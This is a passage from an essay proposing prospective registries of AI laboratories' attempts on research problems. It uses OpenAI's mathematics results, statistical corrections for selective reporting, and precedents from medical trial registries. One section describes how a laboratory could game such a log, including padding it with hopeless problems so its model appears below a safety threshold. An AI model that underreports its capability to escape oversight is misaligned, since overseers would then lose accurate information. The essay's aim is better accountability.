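OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. OpenAI said it had drawn on the panel's recommendations, but it followed them only in part.

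| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Given for ten of the 372 |
| Time and cost for each result | An average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems tried, but no list of the failures |
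| How the laboratory chose the problems | Not explained in the announcement |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for about 42 per cent at first |
| A repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, while it explores alternatives |

AGMAI had also asked laboratories to stop testing proprietary models on advanced mathematical problems. TechSpot reported that OpenAI did not agree. OpenAI argued that testing its internal models helps it develop tools for scientists, and said it was working towards releasing this one. If laboratories accepted the request, there would be no hidden attempts on closed models to count, but as long as they don't, outsiders depend on the laboratories' own records.

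The recommendations leave two gaps in those records. They apply only when a laboratory releases results, so a laboratory that tries 4,000 problems and solves none does not have to report anything. The laboratory also decides which failures were "comparable" after it knows which problems the model solved. theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten August results. If that were true and OpenAI judged only 40 of the 490 failures to be comparable, it could report a hit rate of 20 per cent instead of 2. Prospective registration closes both gaps because the laboratory has to list each problem before anyone knows the outcome.

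### A minimal attempt log

The laboratory would open an entry before the first run on a problem and complete it after the last run. The first five fields in the table belong to the registration, and the laboratory would fill in the rest as the work proceeds.

| Field | What the laboratory enters | Correction it makes possible or unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and source | Exact statement and the list it came from | Separate hit rates for easy and hard lists; no double counting |
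| Reason for choice | Whole list, random sample, or staff judgement | Shows whether the rate can stand for the rest of the list |
| Registration time | Date and time before the first run | Gives the denominator, so nobody needs a fail-safe *N* or z-curve to guess it |
| Model and tools | Exact version, software, access to the internet and papers | Separates changes in ability from changes in set-up |
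| Budget and stopping rule | Maximum spending and time, and when to stop early | A hit rate at a fixed budget |
| Number of runs | Every run, with its cost | Correction for the winner's curse; success rate per run |
| Human input | Hints, edits and choices between answers | Separate rates for assisted and unassisted attempts |
| Outcome | Solved, partly solved, failed, abandoned or crashed | Makes a selection model unnecessary if complete |
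| Checker | Who or what accepted the result, and by which standard | A recount under a stricter standard |
| Prior literature | What a search found, and its date | A recount without rediscoveries |
| Date of disclosure | When the outcome became public, if it did | Reporting probabilities for wins and failures |

Epoch AI's runs of GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős conjectures show that most of this is practical. Adamczewski and Bloom published the source of each conjecture, how Bloom chose it, the tools, the $300 limit, the number of runs and the program that checked the proofs.

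A log would need to name the model version behind each run, because a laboratory may use a model that it is still training. For the first round of First Proof, OpenAI prompted several versions of its model as training went on. It also passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT to check and polish them, so a log of that work would need to record ChatGPT as a tool.

Budgets can also change during an attempt. Suppose staff register a limit of $300, but when the money runs out they see a promising argument and let the model continue to $1,000. If it then finds a proof, the attempt is a failure at $300 and a success at $1,000. The log should keep the original limit and add the extension as a dated amendment. Without the amendment, an analyst would count the attempt as a success at $300.

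The outcome field needs at least the five categories in the table, so that analysts can exclude crashed runs but still count abandoned ones as failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) proposes a similar distinction for science in general, separating failures caused by a flawed method, sound experiments with a negative result, and cases where nobody can tell which occurred. Lee calls the scheme preliminary and untested. The third category would be common in an AI log, because a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the prompt was poor.

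For machine-learning results, the "checker" entry also needs to include the baseline they had to beat. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of the 82, 93 per cent claimed to outperform standard numerical methods, but 79 per cent of those claims relied on weak baselines. A log that recorded only "better than the baseline" would count all those claims as hits.

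In August, mathematicians found earlier versions of key ideas from OpenAI's ten results. OpenAI told Scientific American that it planned small updates to the paper. A dated literature search in the log could have shown readers which earlier papers the staff knew about when they wrote the announcement.

### Corrections when outcomes stay private

If a laboratory registered every attempt but published only some of the outcomes, its data would be censored instead of truncated. Statisticians have developed corrections for medical trials with this problem. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (Huang et al., 2023) uses the registered but unpublished trials to estimate the chance of publication. Each published result is then divided by that chance, as in the example of the restaurant reviews. The registry helps because the weighted results have to add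 up to the registered totals.

Suppose a laboratory registers 500 attempts, 100 on an easier list of problems and 400 on a harder one. It publishes 74 outcomes.

| | Registered attempts | Published wins | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier list | 100 | 20 | 6 |
| Harder list | 400 | 10 | 38 |

The visible hit rate is 30 in 74, or 41 per cent. Let each published win stand for *a* actual wins, and each published failure for *b* actual failures. If these numbers are the same on both lists, then

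20*a* + 6*b* = 100

10*a* + 38*b* = 400.

The solution is *a* = 2 and *b* = 10, so the laboratory published half of its wins and a tenth of its failures. The analyst can now calculate that it had 60 wins in 500 attempts, a hit rate of 12 per cent, even though it never disclosed 426 of the outcomes. The total of 500 alone gives only one equation with two unknowns, so the analyst also needs the "source" field, which divides the attempts into groups with different hit rates.

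The method assumes that the chance of publication depends only on the outcome. If the laboratory published 90 per cent of its wins on the harder list, because they were more impressive, readers would see 18 wins there instead of 10. The equations would then give a hit rate of about 16 per cent, although the true rate would still be 12.

Chance matters even more in a registry this small. If four failures on the easier list had become public instead of six, the estimate would be 18 per cent. If eight had, the equations would imply fewer wins than the 30 already published. With ten times as many attempts, ordinary variation in that count would move the estimate by only about 2.4 percentage points.

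The medical version uses the trials' registered sample sizes instead of the two lists. A smooth curve relates the chance of publication to a trial's t-statistic (its result divided by its standard error). Hu and colleagues caution that such methods are valid only if the analyst chooses the right kind of curve. That is hard to judge from a few trials, so many researchers recommend trying several kinds of curve.

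#### Filling in the Copas model

Huang, Komukai and colleagues (2021) used registries to estimate parameters of the Copas selection model. If a registry lists planned sample sizes, analysts can estimate γ₀ and γ₁, the constants that govern the chance of publication, instead of trying a range of values.

For example, suppose a laboratory tests changes to its training code. It registers 100 experiments with few repeat runs, which have a standard error of 2 percentage points, and publishes 16. It registers 40 with more repeats and a standard error of 1 point, and publishes 20. On the standard bell curve, shares of 16 and 50 per cent correspond to average reporting scores of −1 and 0. In the Copas model the average score is γ₀ + γ₁ ÷ standard error, so

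γ₀ + γ₁ ÷ 2 = −1

γ₀ + γ₁ = 0,

which gives γ₀ = −2 and γ₁ = 2.

If every change has the same true effect, selection raises the average published result by

ρ × standard error × φ(*u*) ÷ Φ(*u*),

where *u* is the average reporting score and ρ, as before, measures selective reporting. That is 3.05ρ for the less precise experiments and 0.80ρ for the others. Suppose the published speed-ups average 3.5 per cent in the first group and 2.4 per cent in the second. The difference of 1.1 points implies that ρ is about 0.49, and subtracting the bias from either average leaves a true speed-up of about 2.0 per cent.

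This method works only if precision is unrelated to the true effect. Engineers often repeat an experiment because the first run looked good, so the most precise results would come from the best changes. The analyst would therefore have to use the number of repeats the laboratory planned at registration, not the number it ran.

### What registration did in medicine

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8 per cent). The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and registering a trial there before publication was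 strongly associated with finding no benefit.

Registration works here by fixing the main outcome in advance. A heart trial can measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and more. If a drug does nothing and researchers can choose among five independent outcomes, at least one will be significant 23 per cent of the time. An AI laboratory has the same freedom when it decides after a run which question the model has answered.

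We can't confidently attribute the whole drop from 57 to 8 per cent to registration, because the study compares two periods and other things changed between them. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations. The share of trials with a placebo group had not changed, and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. But patients' ordinary treatment had improved by 2000, which left less for a new drug to add. The hit rate in AI research could likewise fall because records improved or because the remaining problems were harder.

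Some psychology journals accept "Registered Reports", a format in which the journal promises, before a study has results, to publish it. Lee cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues of papers from the same period, in which 96 per cent of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, against 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose this format for their riskier ideas, so the gap probably overstates the effect of registration.

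#### Compliance with reporting laws

A registry also needs people to complete their entries. A US law of 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing, and allows fines of over $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 41 per cent of them on time and 64 per cent by the end of the study, and the regulator had not fined anyone.

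Reporting was no better in Europe. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found results for half of the 7,274 trials whose results were due on the EU's register. Companies had reported results for 68 per cent of their trials, and universities and other non-commercial sponsors for only 11 per cent.

These studies were possible because the missing trials were on a list. Suppose half of the American trials that reported results had been positive. With 36 per cent of the results missing, the share of all trials that were positive would be between 32 and 68 per cent. That range is wide, but a list of published successes alone could not have put the upper limit below 100 per cent.

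### Objections from the laboratories

The most serious objection is confidentiality. A list of problems shows competitors what a laboratory is working on, and in machine learning it could reveal an unreleased method. Lee raises this competitive risk but does not solve it.

A laboratory could use a cryptographic hash function to register an attempt without revealing it. The function turns a file describing the attempt into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string, and any change to the file produces a different string. The laboratory would publish the string before the first run and could release the file years later, when anyone could check that the two match. It should add random characters to the file so that a rival can't guess the problem and test the guess. The public would know from the start how many attempts there were, and would notice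 if the laboratory later released only the files for those that succeeded.

This proves only that an entry existed on a certain date. A laboratory could still run its model on a problem without registering the attempt, so a registry also needs audits.

The second objection is cost. Registering 4,000 problems would cost $100,000 if an employee spent 15 minutes on each, at an assumed $100 an hour. The computing for 4,000 attempts would cost $400,000 to $4 million at Leech and colleagues' rough price of $100 to $1,000 per result, so registration could add 2.5 to 25 per cent to the computing cost. But most of the fields are the same for every problem in a batch, and software can record the runs and their costs. Karpathy's *autoresearch* program already logs every experiment automatically.

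Records of failed attempts would also help other researchers avoid repeating them. Lee argues that language models make large records of failure practical to search. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) recommends databases of negative results for AI systems that do science. A system that reads mostly published successes may propose an idea that has already failed. By Chauhan's estimate, psychology papers present about 92 per cent of their hypotheses as successful, while only about 36 per cent of results held up in a replication project. Chauhan acknowledges that the gap may be much smaller in mathematics.

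Lee warns that a flood of careless failure reports could be worse than no reports. That is a good reason not to write a paper about each failed run, but it hardly applies to log entries, which nobody has to read one by one.

#### Gaming the log

A laboratory could improve its hit rate by recording fifty failed runs as one attempt, or by splitting a solved problem into several. Suppose a model makes five runs on each of 100 problems, at $200 per run, and solves ten of the problems once each. The hit rate is 10 per cent per problem and 2 per cent per run, and the average cost per solution is $10,000. If the log lists every run and its cost, merging failures cannot change the hit rate per run or the cost per solution. Taking the problems from an outside list prevents the laboratory from splitting its successes.

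Padding is harder to prevent. If a model solves two of 100 hard problems, the laboratory could add 900 easy ones, of which the model solves 810, and report a hit rate of 81 per cent. The "source" field would let readers separate the two lists and see rates of 2 and 90 per cent. A laboratory may also want its model to appear less capable, for instance if a safety rule applied to models above a certain level of research ability. It could then pad the log with hopeless problems, which readers could separate out in the same way.

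Informal pilot runs might be the biggest loophole. Staff could try a model on 1,000 problems at $5 each, register the 100 that looked promising and have the model solve 30 of them. The log would show a success rate of 30 per cent, although the model solved only 3 per cent of the problems it was tried on. First Proof's organisers also dropped two problems from the second round after trying them on AI models, though they disclosed this.

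Under the simplest rule, any run in which the model receives the problem statement counts as an attempt, however small its budget. The log would then contain 1,000 attempts at $5 and 100 at the larger budget, and both hit rates would be informative. Employees will sometimes forget to log a quick chatbot question, but software that opens an entry whenever an internal model receives a problem from a known list would catch many of these cases.

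A laboratory could use its log to calculate the hit rate of its own programme, but not that of all the people who use its models. Epoch AI points out that both hobbyists and mathematicians can try AI systems on the Erdős problems, so nobody can expect a complete account of who tried what.

### Audits and outside tests

An auditor could check a log against records the laboratory keeps for other purposes, such as computing bills or the schedules of its own machines. The auditor would draw jobs at random from these records and check that each research attempt among them appears in the log. If 5 per cent of all jobs were unlogged attempts, a sample of 59 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). If the share were 1 per cent, the auditor would need 299 jobs for the same chance. Drawing jobs in proportion to their cost would make expensive ones more likely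 to be checked.

The auditor also has to recognise an attempt, and a laboratory could disguise an attempt as routine testing. The automated auditor that Luo and colleagues tested misjudged about a quarter of projects, even with logs and code.

A second kind of audit could estimate how many successes a laboratory has withheld. About 3,630 of the problems OpenAI tried for its October release led to no published result. If an auditor examined 100 of these at random and found no hidden solutions, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that at most about 107 of the 3,630, or just under 3 per cent, had one. The hit rate, counting partial results as OpenAI did, would then lie between 9.3 and 12 per cent. OpenAI would not have to publish any failures, but the auditor would need access to its confidential records.

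Someone also has to compare the log with the announcements. For the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. In 58 of them, they found outcomes misreported badly enough to need a correction letter, although the plans were public and the journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that forbid such misreporting.

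A university or learned society could host the registry. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians from academia, government and industry called for connected, curated repositories of mathematics. A repository for AI-generated results could store the registrations next to the papers, outside the laboratories' control.

#### Testing by third parties

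Outside testers can avoid relying on a laboratory's log by making the attempts themselves. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes tests of new models on a collection of open problems. Each model gets four runs per problem and may write up to a million tokens in each. If a program accepts a solution, Epoch notes this on the problem's page, but adds the solution to the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

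Such tests give a hit rate for a known budget and list. They can't show how often a laboratory succeeds with its own budget and tools, and they require access to the model. OpenAI gave Epoch a version of Astra before its release, but the model behind the October results was still unreleased when the papers came out.

#### Measuring the automation of AI research

Laboratories and evaluators have proposed measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and a log would improve several of them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined its highest risk level for self-improvement partly by speed. A model would reach that level if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

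That measure shows faster progress but not its cause. A laboratory could speed up because a larger share of its agents' experiments succeed or because it runs ten times as many. Progress of the second kind would slow if the computing budget stopped growing. METR's "expenditure horizon", which compares the costs of agents and people, also depends on the cost of failed runs. A log of the number of runs, their costs and their outcomes would supply the information that both measures lack.

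#### Is there a legal duty to report?

The main laws on advanced AI do not require laboratories to count failed research attempts or disclose how many problems their models have tried. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, and those with the most powerful models must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

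An AI company that invented a success rate could be penalized under rules against deceptive advertising, but those rules don't require it to publish one.
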